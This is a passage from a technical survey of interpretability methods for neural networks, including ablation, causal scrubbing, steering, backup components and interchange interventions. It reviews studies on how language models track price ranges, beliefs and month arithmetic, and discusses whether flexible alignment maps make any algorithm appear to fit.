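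| Ablation of a | 27 + 64 | 21 + 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 (s = 3) | 85 (s = −3) |
| Zero | 91 (s = 3) | 85 (s = −3) |
| Mean | 91 (s = 3) | 85 (s = −0.3) |
| Resampling | 91 (s = 3) | 85 in 55% of cases, 95 in 45% |

Zero ablation has no effect on any sum, because zero is the value that means "no carry". Resampling often inserts a carry where there was none, so its effects resemble those of patching. Mueller regards zero ablation as unprincipled unless zero is a component's default value, as it is for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Mean ablation has a similar problem, because the mean may be a value that never occurs. For example, if the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is the centre.

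When an ablation damages a behaviour, it shows at most that the network needed the component's usual value, given the replacement value and how the rest of the network responded. Geiger and colleagues represent this with an algorithm whose output depends on the input and on a switch for whether the ablation took place. The algorithm gives the network's normal output when the switch is off and the damaged behaviour that the researcher predicted when it is on. It has no variable for a carry or any other concept, so researchers can use it to test whether the network uses something but not how.

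Concept erasure is an ablation that aims to remove only one kind of information from a hidden state. In the simplest case, a direction v of length 1 encodes the concept, and the intervention is

h′ = h − (v · h)v,

which leaves the state with nothing along v. The researcher also has to say which ability should suffer. If the concept is "dog", a model that writes captions for images should get worse at images of dogs and stay the same on all others. Geiger and colleagues use the same algorithm with a switch here, and its output function specifies both the damage and what should survive. If the prediction holds, the network was using the erased information for that ability. Erasing the carry from a would still have no effect on the answer to 27 + 64, because b would supply it.

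Researchers also use ablation to show that a small part of a network is enough to produce a behaviour. They propose a circuit, which is a set of components and connections, and ablate every connection outside it. If the behaviour survives, the circuit can produce it without the information that the other connections normally carry. In the algorithm, turning on the switch now preserves the behaviour instead of damaging it.

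### Causal scrubbing and its disagreements with causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed in 2022, starts from an algorithm but never intervenes on it. The algorithm only determines which of the network's values should be interchangeable:

1. Take a base input and compute every variable in the algorithm.
2. For each component that belongs to a variable, substitute a value from a random input on which that variable is the same.
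3. For everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant, substitute values from random inputs without this restriction.
4. Check how much of the network's performance survives.

Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and draws new inputs for each connection. If the network's performance doesn't drop, the explanation includes everything the network needed on those inputs, and the values that the explanation groups together can replace each other.

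One possible explanation is that a holds the carry and b is irrelevant. To test it, scrubbing keeps a at its correct value but draws b at random. In the 55% of sums without a carry, the random b introduces one 45% of the time. The network therefore gets 24.75% of all sums wrong, which shows that the explanation is incomplete.

Scrubbing cannot distinguish two explanations that include both components but combine them differently. In the "either" algorithm, the tens digit goes up if a or b is 1. In the "both" algorithm, it goes up only if a and b are both 1. The two algorithms give identical answers on ordinary inputs, where a and b are always equal. Scrubbing accepts each with a perfect score because it replaces a and b only with values from sums with the same carry, so a and b never differ. An interchange intervention can make them differ. Copying a from 27 + 64 into 21 + 64 changes the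 network's answer to 95, as the "either" algorithm predicts. The "both" algorithm predicts 85, so causal abstraction rejects it.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a writer who signs as Erik describes a more extreme case. Suppose every variable in an explanation stores all of its inputs. No two different inputs then share the same values, so scrubbing changes nothing, and the explanation passes without explaining anything. It would normally fail a test by interchange interventions because its output doesn't match the network's.

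Geiger and colleagues conclude that scrubbing does not establish a correspondence between interventions on the network and interventions on the proposed algorithm. They represent scrubbing with the same switch they use for a circuit test. Turning the switch on means scrubbing the network, which should still show the behaviour.

Scrubbing can also be the stricter test. Suppose component B sends its value both to C and to the output, and C sends its own value to the output. If we swap B in the usual way, C and the output receive the same new value. Scrubbing treats the two routes separately, so the output can receive B's value from one input while C combines B's value from a second input with other information from a third. C may then take a value that no single input produces, and an explanation that passes every ordinary swap may fail. Testing the routes separately can require much more computation,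 because their number can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. A commenter on Erik's post sees this separation more as a way to state finer hypotheses than as added strictness. One such hypothesis is that a head matters only to one particular later head.

The original version of scrubbing also compares average performance instead of checking each input. If the substitutions raise the network's error on half of the inputs and reduce it by the same amount on the other half, the average stays the same. Averaging is not essential to scrubbing, and Erik notes that researchers could combine the method's parts differently.

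Scrubbing and the usual interchange tests check only the output, although the full definition of abstraction also covers intermediate variables. Suppose an algorithm contains an invented variable that never affects its answer, and a researcher assigns this variable to an idle neuron. Every swap then counts as a success because it changes neither the algorithm's output nor the network's. Erik's proposal, locally consistent abstraction, would detect this by learning how to translate each component's values and checking every step of the computation. But it can miss a second copy of a mechanism, such as b, when the explanation mentions only the first.

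### Steering, and what each method can establish

In steering, the researcher adds a fixed vector v to a hidden state h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the model's text changes in the desired way. The vector doesn't have to come from a source input, and the new state may be one that no input produces.

Suppose the invented network has a third component, c, which is 0 on every input, and its score is s = 6 · max(a, b) + 6c − 3. Adding 1 to c turns 85 into 95, but copying c from another run changes nothing, because c is 0 there too. Steering shows that a researcher can control the output through c, although c plays no part in how the network adds. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about states that are constant across inputs. They can still describe steering as causal abstraction by letting the map ω translate steering interventions into settings of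 an algorithm's variable. The resulting algorithm describes how to control the network, but may not describe how the network normally reasons.

The table shows what a positive result from each method supports. "No" means that the method by itself leaves the question open.

| Method | Is the component needed? | Is it enough to change the answer? | Does it mediate the input's effect? | Does it play the variable's specific role? |
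|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Yes, for the replacement used | No | No | No |
| Concept erasure | Yes, for the erased information | No | No | No |
| Activation patching | Only if removing the property by patching also works | Yes | Yes, at least in part | No |
| Path patching | No | Yes, through the tested connection | Yes, for the tested connection | No |
| Complete mediation, by Geiger and colleagues' definition | Yes, for the change of input tested | No | Yes | No |
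| Causal scrubbing | No | The explanation's parts are enough to preserve the answer | No | Only in which values can replace each other |
| Steering | No | Yes | No | No |
| Interchange interventions matched to an algorithm | If the algorithm predicts it | If the algorithm predicts it | If the algorithm predicts it | Yes, for the swaps tested |

### Backup components

In the invented network, a and b are active at the same time, but in a trained network one component may take over only after another fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with seven billion parameters and 32 layers. They measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed.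 The total effect is the change in that score when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also disrupt the layers that depend on the missing information. In the examples McGrath and colleagues give, when they replaced an attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward networks, which normally suppress the preferred answer, also suppressed it less.

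In the middle layers, where this was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly contributes 2 points would lower the score by only about 0.6. A researcher who ranks components by how much ablating them lowers the score would rank this layer far too low.

McGrath and colleagues reduce the problem to one equation:

y = x + f(x, u),

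where x is normally equal to the input u. In a network that repairs itself, f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise. The output is u either way, so setting x to 0 has no total effect, although x supplies the whole output in a normal run. If instead f is always −x, a later component erases whatever x contributes. The output is then always 0, and ablating x again changes nothing. A missing ablation effect cannot distinguish these two networks.

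Measuring direct effects would reveal x in both networks, but it misses causes that act indirectly. Early layers in the language model have almost no direct effect on the answer, but ablating one had a large total effect because early layers influence the answer through later ones.

An earlier study of GPT-2 Small had found similar backup heads and suggested that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, might have caused them. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails.

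Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the hidden state. In five of seven families of open models, neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the missing direction, as a backup would.

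Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that these corrections may explain why steering can require up to ten times a feature's highest normal value. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so corrections between neighbouring layers can't explain its backup heads.

### Two sufficient causes, and joint interventions

Philosophers have long discussed both kinds of redundancy. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined. The bottle breaks whichever throw we prevent, so preventing one throw at a time reveals no cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's. Backup components are an example of this second kind.

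Backups and simultaneous causes need different remedies because they produce different evidence. To find a backup, a researcher can ablate a component already known to matter and then search again, since the backup now affects the output. With two simultaneous causes, the search may not find a first component to ablate. Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by ablating components when they are active and inserting high values when they are not. In the invented network, the second test finds a and b separately, because a high value in either can produce a carry in 21 + 64.

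Intervening on a and b together then shows how they combine. Setting only one of them to 0 during 27 + 64 still gives 91, while setting both to 0 gives 81. The "either" algorithm predicts all three results, so even the two ablations that change nothing are evidence for it.

The number of combinations limits this approach. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time, as in part of Vig and colleagues' study. But in the invented network, a greedy search that relied only on ablation couldn't choose a first component, because ablating a or b alone has no effect. It would need to insert values as well.

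It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although redundancy is common. Usually, several components each add to a score, and ablation can detect each contribution. A contribution can still fall below the threshold that researchers set for including a component in a circuit.

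### Causes whose effects do not carry through

Even if A affects B and B affects the output, A may not affect the output. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

A network can do the same with two equations:

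B = A

y = B − A.

Raising B alone raises y. Raising A raises B by the same amount but also lowers y directly, so y stays at 0. A search that keeps only components with a total effect on y would find B but miss A, which determines B.

The influence is certain to carry through if A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to the output goes through B. Mueller takes these two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and doubts that individual neurons or heads often meet them, since many components influence each neuron and many paths lead around it. A whole hidden state may be enough of a bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret.

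Mueller therefore recommends keeping some components that affect only other components. An earlier study had looked for the circuit that Pythia 70M, a small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit included a feature in the fourth layer that promotes the next item, but nothing that explained what activated it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, and then increasing sequences.

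The new search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, probably because many of the prompts contained such numbers. If researchers keep every local influence, a circuit soon becomes too large to understand. Mueller suggests using more varied prompts, so that features that matter for only one format fall below the threshold, and then testing the circuit on new prompts that differ from the originals in controlled ways.

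## Algorithms found in language models

Four studies published between 2023 and 2026 used interchange interventions to work out how language models solve particular tasks. The models ranged in size from GPT-2 Small to one with 405 billion parameters, and all have public weights. People proposed all the algorithms. The tasks are all short, and the models answer without writing out any reasoning first.

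A high IIA can support the claim that the network has a certain variable, meaning that part of a hidden state plays that variable's role in the algorithm. It can also support the stronger claim that the network carries out the whole algorithm, meaning that the two agree after every intervention on one or more of the algorithm's variables. An algorithm with only one intermediate variable is easier to confirm because it doesn't specify how the network computes that variable or gets from it to the answer.

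### Is the price within the range?

In 2023, Wu and colleagues told Alpaca to answer yes if a price fell within a given range, such as $3.00 to $8.00, and no otherwise. They used only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because of Alpaca's errors on others, and it was right 85% of the time. They proposed four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

| Algorithm | What it stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
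|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Both bounds | Whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range, for comparing its distance from the price with half the range's width | 70% | about 60% |
| Whole range | Both bounds as a single value | 72% | about 60% |

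Wu and colleagues tested all four algorithms with Boundless DAS. The first two fit well. The other two beat a random rotation by only 10 to 12 points, so Wu and colleagues reject them. IIA can exceed the model's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an answer that would have been wrong.

These swaps can distinguish the result of a comparison from the final answer. Suppose the range is $3.00 to $8.00, the base price is $2.00 and the source price is $9.00. The right answer to both prompts is no. But $9.00 is above the lower bound, so copying the result of that comparison into the base should change the answer to yes.

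One of the best locations for the algorithm that checks both bounds was in layer 10, shortly after the price. IIA there was 83%, compared with 53% for a random rotation. It fell at the next few positions and was high again at the last token of the prompt. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes the comparisons soon after reading the price and later copies the results to the last token.

The alignment also worked on new prompts. The subspace for the lower-bound check still worked with another price range. For the algorithm with both bounds, the best IIA was still 83% when unrelated text preceded the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the new answer words, the subspace failed mainly at the last token in the last few layers, where Alpaca seems to combine the result with the words it is about to write.

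On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly, the best IIA was 71%, and the locations that scored well were mostly the same. Alpaca may therefore make the same comparisons on these prompts but narrowly miss the right answer. None of the four algorithms can explain these errors, because they always give the right answer.

The study localized the two comparisons but did not verify a whole algorithm or show how Alpaca compares two prices. The lower-bound algorithm, which has the highest score, still checks the upper bound inside its output function, so its score doesn't imply that Alpaca ignores that bound. Wu and colleagues used only one source input per swap, so they never took the two comparisons from different inputs. Alpaca may also compute the midpoint despite the midpoint's low scores because, as they point out, their method could miss a variable that the network stores in a highly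 non-linear way.

### What does Carla believe is in the cup?

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tests a more detailed algorithm on short stories about beliefs. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the prompt explains that characters have beliefs only about what they do or see. The correct answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is about the bottle. On such stories, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered correctly about 95% of the time, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 72% of the time.

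The proposed algorithm works with the order in which things appear:

1. Number the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each number 1 of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each number 2.
2. With each drink, store its own number and the numbers of its character and container.
3. When the question comes, look up the numbers of the character and the container it mentions. Find the drink stored with the same two numbers, and retrieve that drink's number.
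4. Use the drink's number to find the word itself, and give it as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 *lookbacks*. In each one, a later token holds a pointer, and an earlier token holds a matching address next to the information to be retrieved. Attention compares the two and brings the information forward if they match. This suits a model that processes text from left to right, because it can store the story before the question appears.

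The strongest evidence comes from swaps at the last token of the prompt. The base is the story above with a question about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the source, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Copying the source's hidden state into the base run at a layer after 56 changes the answer to "tea", so the state there already holds the word. Copying it at a layer between 34 and 52 changes the answer to "beer", which neither run gives by itself. Tea is the first drink in the source and beer is the first drink in the base, so the swap must have transferred the drink's position rather than the word. This rules out the simpler idea that the model brings the word straight to the last token.

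Other swaps on the same base test the earlier steps:

| Hidden states replaced | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | after 56 | "tea", the source's answer |
| Last token | 34–52 | "beer", the first drink in the base |
| Both drinks, with states from a story that has the two sentences in reverse order | 33–38 | "beer" |
| The characters and containers, while the drinks keep their original states | 20–34 | "beer" |

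In the third test, each drink's state comes from the same word in the other story, so the word stays the same but its numbers change. "Beer" now carries the numbers for Carla and the cup, so the model answers "beer", even though Carla still fills the cup with coffee in the text.

In the fourth test, if the drinks do not keep their original states, changing the numbers of the characters and containers changes both the pointer and the addresses. The pointer and addresses still match, so the answer should remain "coffee". As predicted, the swap had little effect in this case.

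Each experiment used 80 pairs of prompts, and the swap after layer 56 succeeded on all 80. Even if the pairs are independent, Asiaee's formula gives a margin of 15 percentage points. Prakash and colleagues got similar results when they repeated most of the tests on smaller subspaces, which they found by selecting from the directions along which the hidden states vary.

For stories in which the characters can't see each other, this comes close to verifying a whole algorithm. The researchers found a location for each number, pointer and address, and the layers follow the order of the steps. But they tested the steps in separate experiments, and their algorithm does not fully explain the answer "unknown", because the published pseudocode returns nothing when no drink matches the question. The task is also simpler than the word "belief" suggests. A character who can't see the other's actions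 believes only what follows from their own actions, so the model only has to identify who filled what.

Beliefs become harder to track when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model then uses a third lookback, in which the question tokens retrieve information from the sentence about who can see whom. They copied hidden states from a story in which one character could see the other's actions into a story in which the character could not. Replacing the states of the sentence about who can see whom changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink in layers 10 to 23. Replacing the states of the question and answer tokens had this effect only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets of states were replaced.

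Prakash and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that changing only one set of states leaves a pointer that does not match its address. But the gap would also appear if ordinary attention moved the information in several steps between layers 24 and 31, since each swap would then replace only part of it. The researchers also could not determine what this lookback retrieves. Blocking attention between particular sentences suggested that it retrieves the number of the observed character, but they describe this as speculation. The third lookback is therefore less certain than the other two.

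The experiments gave similar results on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although the researchers swapped only whole hidden states in these two models. When they added a third character, container and drink to the stories, all three models could still answer if no character saw another, but none was reliable if one did. They ran swaps on the longer stories only in the Qwen model, and only on those in which no character saw another.

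Prakash and colleagues also tried several of the tests on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the pointer to the answer appeared in nearly the same layers as before, but in a substantially different subspace. A subspace that holds a variable for one kind of story may therefore not hold it for another. They leave explaining this difference to future work.

### What month is six months after August?

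In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers addition questions about months, weekdays and hours. When the number to add was no more than a full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

A language model could find the month six months after August in at least two ways. It could go six steps around a circle of twelve months to February, or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. Earlier research made the first method plausible by finding that language models represent months and weekdays in circles and that small transformers trained on modular addition use periodic functions.

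Feucht and colleagues used DAS at the last token to find the starting month, the number to add and the result. Just before the feed-forward network in layer 18, swapping either the starting month or the number to add gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while the IIA for the result reached 100%. The same change occurred there for weekdays and hours.

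This shows where the model combines the two inputs, but not how. A swap between two questions about months should make the model answer "February" whether it transfers the number 14 or February itself. To tell the two algorithms apart, Feucht and colleagues swapped states between questions about months and ordinary sums.

When researchers copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Swaps from sums into the three kinds of question gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they were about as accurate as the model is without a swap. When the researchers copied the result for six months after August into a sum, the model tended to answer 14, not 2. It also distinguished between totals that correspond to the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March. More than 60% of the swaps from months gave the expected total, counting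 answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The swaps never produced a month as the answer to a sum.

These results are evidence against a single rotation around a circle of twelve, which would not distinguish 3 from 15. So are the probe results, which showed a circle of months at the word for the starting month, but no reliable circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

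The swaps also help explain some errors. The month twenty months after October can be found by adding 20 and 10, then converting the total, 30, to June. When the model answered month questions incorrectly, copying its internal result into an addition problem still produced the correct total 63% of the time. In these cases the addition had worked, so the error must have come from converting the total to a month.

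Feucht and colleagues then looked at how the model adds. It represents a total n as a point on each of several circles, with coordinates

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)), for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

The totals 2 and 14 would be the same point on a circle with T = 12, but they are a fifth of a turn apart on the circle with T = 10. Small values of T help distinguish neighbouring numbers, and large ones help determine a number's approximate size. Because the model can add on each circle separately, this method doesn't need a carry, which may be why DAS found only a partial match for a carry in the same model.

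About 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18's feed-forward network, 28 in total, perform most of this computation. Each neuron belongs to a group that responds with one of the periods and writes to the corresponding circle. For example, one neuron with a period of 10 responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00. A neuron's output is the product of two terms. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one term to read the starting point and the other to read the number to add.

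Setting all 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When the researchers set all the other neurons in that feed-forward network to zero, accuracy fell only to 86%. Most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the researchers may have missed some neurons with long periods. Removing only the two neurons with a period of 2 shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as one would expect if these neurons distinguish odd totals from even ones.

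They also steered the model towards other totals by moving the hidden state along the circles, using directions learned from ordinary sums. This worked for months, weekdays and hours, but only after they made the circles ten times larger than normal, so the swaps between sums and months are better evidence of what the model normally does.

Feucht and colleagues found where the model represents the total and explained in some detail how the model computes it. They did not verify the second half of the algorithm, because they did not examine how later layers turn 14 into February. They tested only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

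### Different algorithms for different inputs

A network may process different inputs in different ways, even on a simple task. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10 until it got every sum right. Each of their candidate algorithms has one intermediate variable, which can be one of the numbers (such as X), the sum of two (such as X + Y) or the total of all three. The algorithm that uses the total is trivial. It fits perfectly in every layer but explains nothing, because copying the total just copies the answer.

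DAS, applied to a whole layer at a time, could isolate each of the three numbers up to layer 4, but only their total by layer 11. Between these layers, every algorithm except the trivial one fitted only partly. X + Y fitted better than the other sums of two numbers, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and reaches Z last.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different inputs to different algorithms:

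1. For each algorithm, swap its variable between every pair of inputs and record which swaps succeed.
2. Choose a minimum IIA, such as 90%.
3. Starting with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often, build the largest group on which each algorithm still reaches this minimum.
4. Keep the algorithm with the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat the search on the rest.
5. Assign any inputs that remain to the trivial algorithm.

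The *strength* of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned an algorithm other than the trivial one. Raising the minimum accuracy usually reduces strength because it leaves more inputs without an explanation. In layer 7, combined algorithms covered more inputs than single ones when the minimum was 90% or higher, but not when it was 80%.

A second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not ((not X) and Y)". A model could work outwards from the inner brackets, or it could first rewrite the expression as "X or (not Y)". In layer 10, no single algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on more than half of the 64 inputs. One combination of algorithms, which used X for some inputs and the value of X after applying its own operator for others, reached 100% on 75% of them.

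But swaps with no effect could produce the same figures, because half of the inputs share a value of X and half of the rest share a value of the second variable, for a total of 75%. Another combination covered 88%, more than such swaps could reach if the search uses each algorithm only once. This problem is much smaller for the sums, where at most a tenth of the inputs share a value of X or of X + Y.

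The method finds groups of inputs but does not explain why the network treats them differently, though the classifier that Li and colleagues later added can suggest a reason. Each candidate algorithm also has only one intermediate variable. The experiments can therefore localize X + Y for some of the sums, but they do not test the full sequence of storing X and Y, adding them, and then adding Z.

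## Which maps from network to algorithm may count

Philosophers worried about loose mappings between physical systems and algorithms long before anyone applied such mappings to neural networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a naive definition, practically any physical system performs practically any computation. Under this definition, a system performs a computation whenever we can match its successive states to the computation's successive steps. A rock warming in the sun would then compute 27 + 64 if we labeled one of its states "add 7 and 4", the next "write 1, carry 1" and the one after that "answer 91".

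In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe a reply by the philosopher David Chalmers. He treats the state of a computation as a list of components, such as the digits and the carry, and requires each component to correspond to a part of the physical system. The causal relations among the parts must match the causal relations among the components. The labels on the rock fail this test because nobody can point to a part of the rock that holds the carry, change it from 1 to 0 and get 81.

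Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but it also lets researchers re-describe hidden states with an alignment map before dividing them into parts. If they can use any invertible map, the objection still applies, in a stronger form.

### A map that does the comparing

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small circuit for the pair-comparison task. The inputs A₁ to A₄ are 0 or 1, and there are two hidden variables:

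D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

D₂ = 1 if both pairs match or both differ, otherwise 0.

The circuit computes D₂, the final answer, in one step from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. No variable records whether the second pair matches, and D₁ affects nothing.

An invertible map nevertheless turns this circuit into the familiar algorithm with B₁ and B₂. The map keeps D₁ as B₁, and sets B₂ to 1 if D₁ = D₂ and to 0 otherwise. This gives the right value of B₂ on every input. Swaps work too, for example with (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source:

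1. On the base, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0. The map translates this into B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0.
2. The first pair differs in the source, so copying B₁ changes it to 0. B₂ stays at 0.
3. The inverse map translates the result back. B₂ = 0 means that D₁ and D₂ differ, and D₁ is now 0, so D₂ must be 1.
4. The circuit outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts when both pairs differ.

Copying D₁ alone would have changed nothing. The answer changes because the inverse map compares B₁ with B₂ and writes the result into D₂. The IIA is 100% over all pairs of inputs, but the map performs the last step of the algorithm.

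A rotation could not do this. When base and source differ in B₁, the swap has to raise D₂ from 0 to 1 on some bases and lower it from 1 to 0 on others. But if two bases differ only in D₂ and receive a linear swap from the same source, the base that started with the larger D₂ cannot end up with the smaller one.

### With a free choice of map, every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such a map exists for almost any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. Their theorem covers swaps from one or several sources, including values from runs that already contained a swap. It rests on five assumptions:

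1. The possible inputs form a list that one could number, even if it never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
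5. The network solves the task.

The proof works through the network layer by layer. Applied to the carry, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Give every hidden state that the network can reach a unique serial number, and write a version of it into each of the new coordinates. There are enough real numbers to do this, because the list of inputs is countable.
2. Assign one coordinate to the carry. The serial number in that coordinate identifies the whole input, so it also determines the carry. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1.
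3. Copy this coordinate from 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. The coordinates now contain serial numbers from both sums, which is enough information to work out that the algorithm would answer 32.
4. Define the inverse map so that it sends this combination to a hidden state from which the network answers 32. One such state exists by assumption, and a small enough change to it doesn't alter the answer. There are therefore more than enough of these states to give each combination its own.

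Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its usual answer, which is why the theorem assumes that the network solves the task.

The proof doesn't depend on how the network adds. The map is an enormous lookup table that lists, for every possible swap, the algorithm's answer and a hidden state that makes the network output that answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from data.

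The assumption about hidden states is essential. The hand-built pair-comparison network violates it because several different inputs leave every hidden neuron at zero. The algorithm that compares A₁ with A₃ is therefore still ruled out for that network, however flexible the map is.

Larger networks rarely discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different states, ignoring rounding and treating all token positions in a layer as one state. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a trained pair-comparison network and found no two with the same hidden state.

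The assumption about answers may fail in some language models because their last layer can make certain words impossible to produce. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

### Flexible maps on networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues next tested what a map can learn in practice. They compared three kinds of map: a selection of individual neurons, a rotation as in DAS, and a reversible neural network, whose steps can be undone exactly. Adding layers or neurons to the reversible network makes the map more flexible.

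In trained pair-comparison networks with three layers of 16 neurons, rotations gave results similar to those of the original DAS experiments. IIA for the algorithm that compares both pairs dropped sharply by the third layer. With the flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so a researcher could no longer tell where the network makes the comparisons.

The flexible map also reached an IIA of over 80% in networks with random weights, where chance would be about 50%. This was the best of five runs, but Sutter and colleagues measured it on inputs they had not used to train the map. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

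The exception was the algorithm that stores the first object, for which IIA stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. With only 1,000 training examples, the flexible map scored over 99% on those same examples, but it could not fit 1.28 million. Distances between hidden states may explain why. The first layer reduced the distance between the closest inputs with the same two comparison results from 0.085 to 0.0006, and between the closest inputs with different results from 0.16 to 0.011. The network had kept the objects distinct, but the map would have needed to magnify tiny differences to tell them apart.

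Reversible networks with many layers failed to learn the maps in the theorem only for the algorithm that stores the first object. Geiger and colleagues say, without this qualification, that even such networks could not learn the maps, and they take the experiments to show that the maps are strikingly hard to find.

Flexible maps also failed to distinguish algorithms when Sutter and colleagues knew which one a network used. The task was to evaluate "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". P, Q and R are each true when two objects match. They trained one set of networks to store the two "and" results of the first formula in a layer, and another set to store Q and "P or R". In that layer, with rotations, the right algorithm had a nearly perfect IIA, while the wrong one had about 75% in the first set and 65% in the second. With the flexible map, both algorithms scored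 nearly 100% in both sets.

### Perfect scores in random language models

The experiments on language models used a task called indirect object identification, with sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the re-described hidden state in the middle layer of four models from Pythia, a family of open language models for research, and checked which of the two names the model preferred.

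Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Before training, when their weights were random, all four models reached an IIA of 100% with a flexible map. After training, such a map could still match the two small models to the algorithm, but less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these models' hidden states become too similar in direction for the map to separate them.

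Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to models that fail the task, because an invertible map can't change a model's answer unless coordinates are swapped. But swapping coordinates between two different sentences creates a new combination, which the inverse map can turn into a hidden state that favours the right name.

Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000:

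| Alignment map | IIA during the model's training |
|---|---|
| Flexible, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even with random weights |
| Flexible, 4 layers | Nearly perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Flexible, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Rises with the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect at the end |

So we learn little from a perfect IIA alone, but as the model learns, simpler maps are enough to reach it, which suggests that training makes the variable easier to find. Sutter and colleagues say that the last row inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

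These tests used new sentences but reused the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer find a map that worked on the random model. On the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well. The earlier map for the random model had probably learned how to push that model towards each name.

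### Implementation relative to a class of maps

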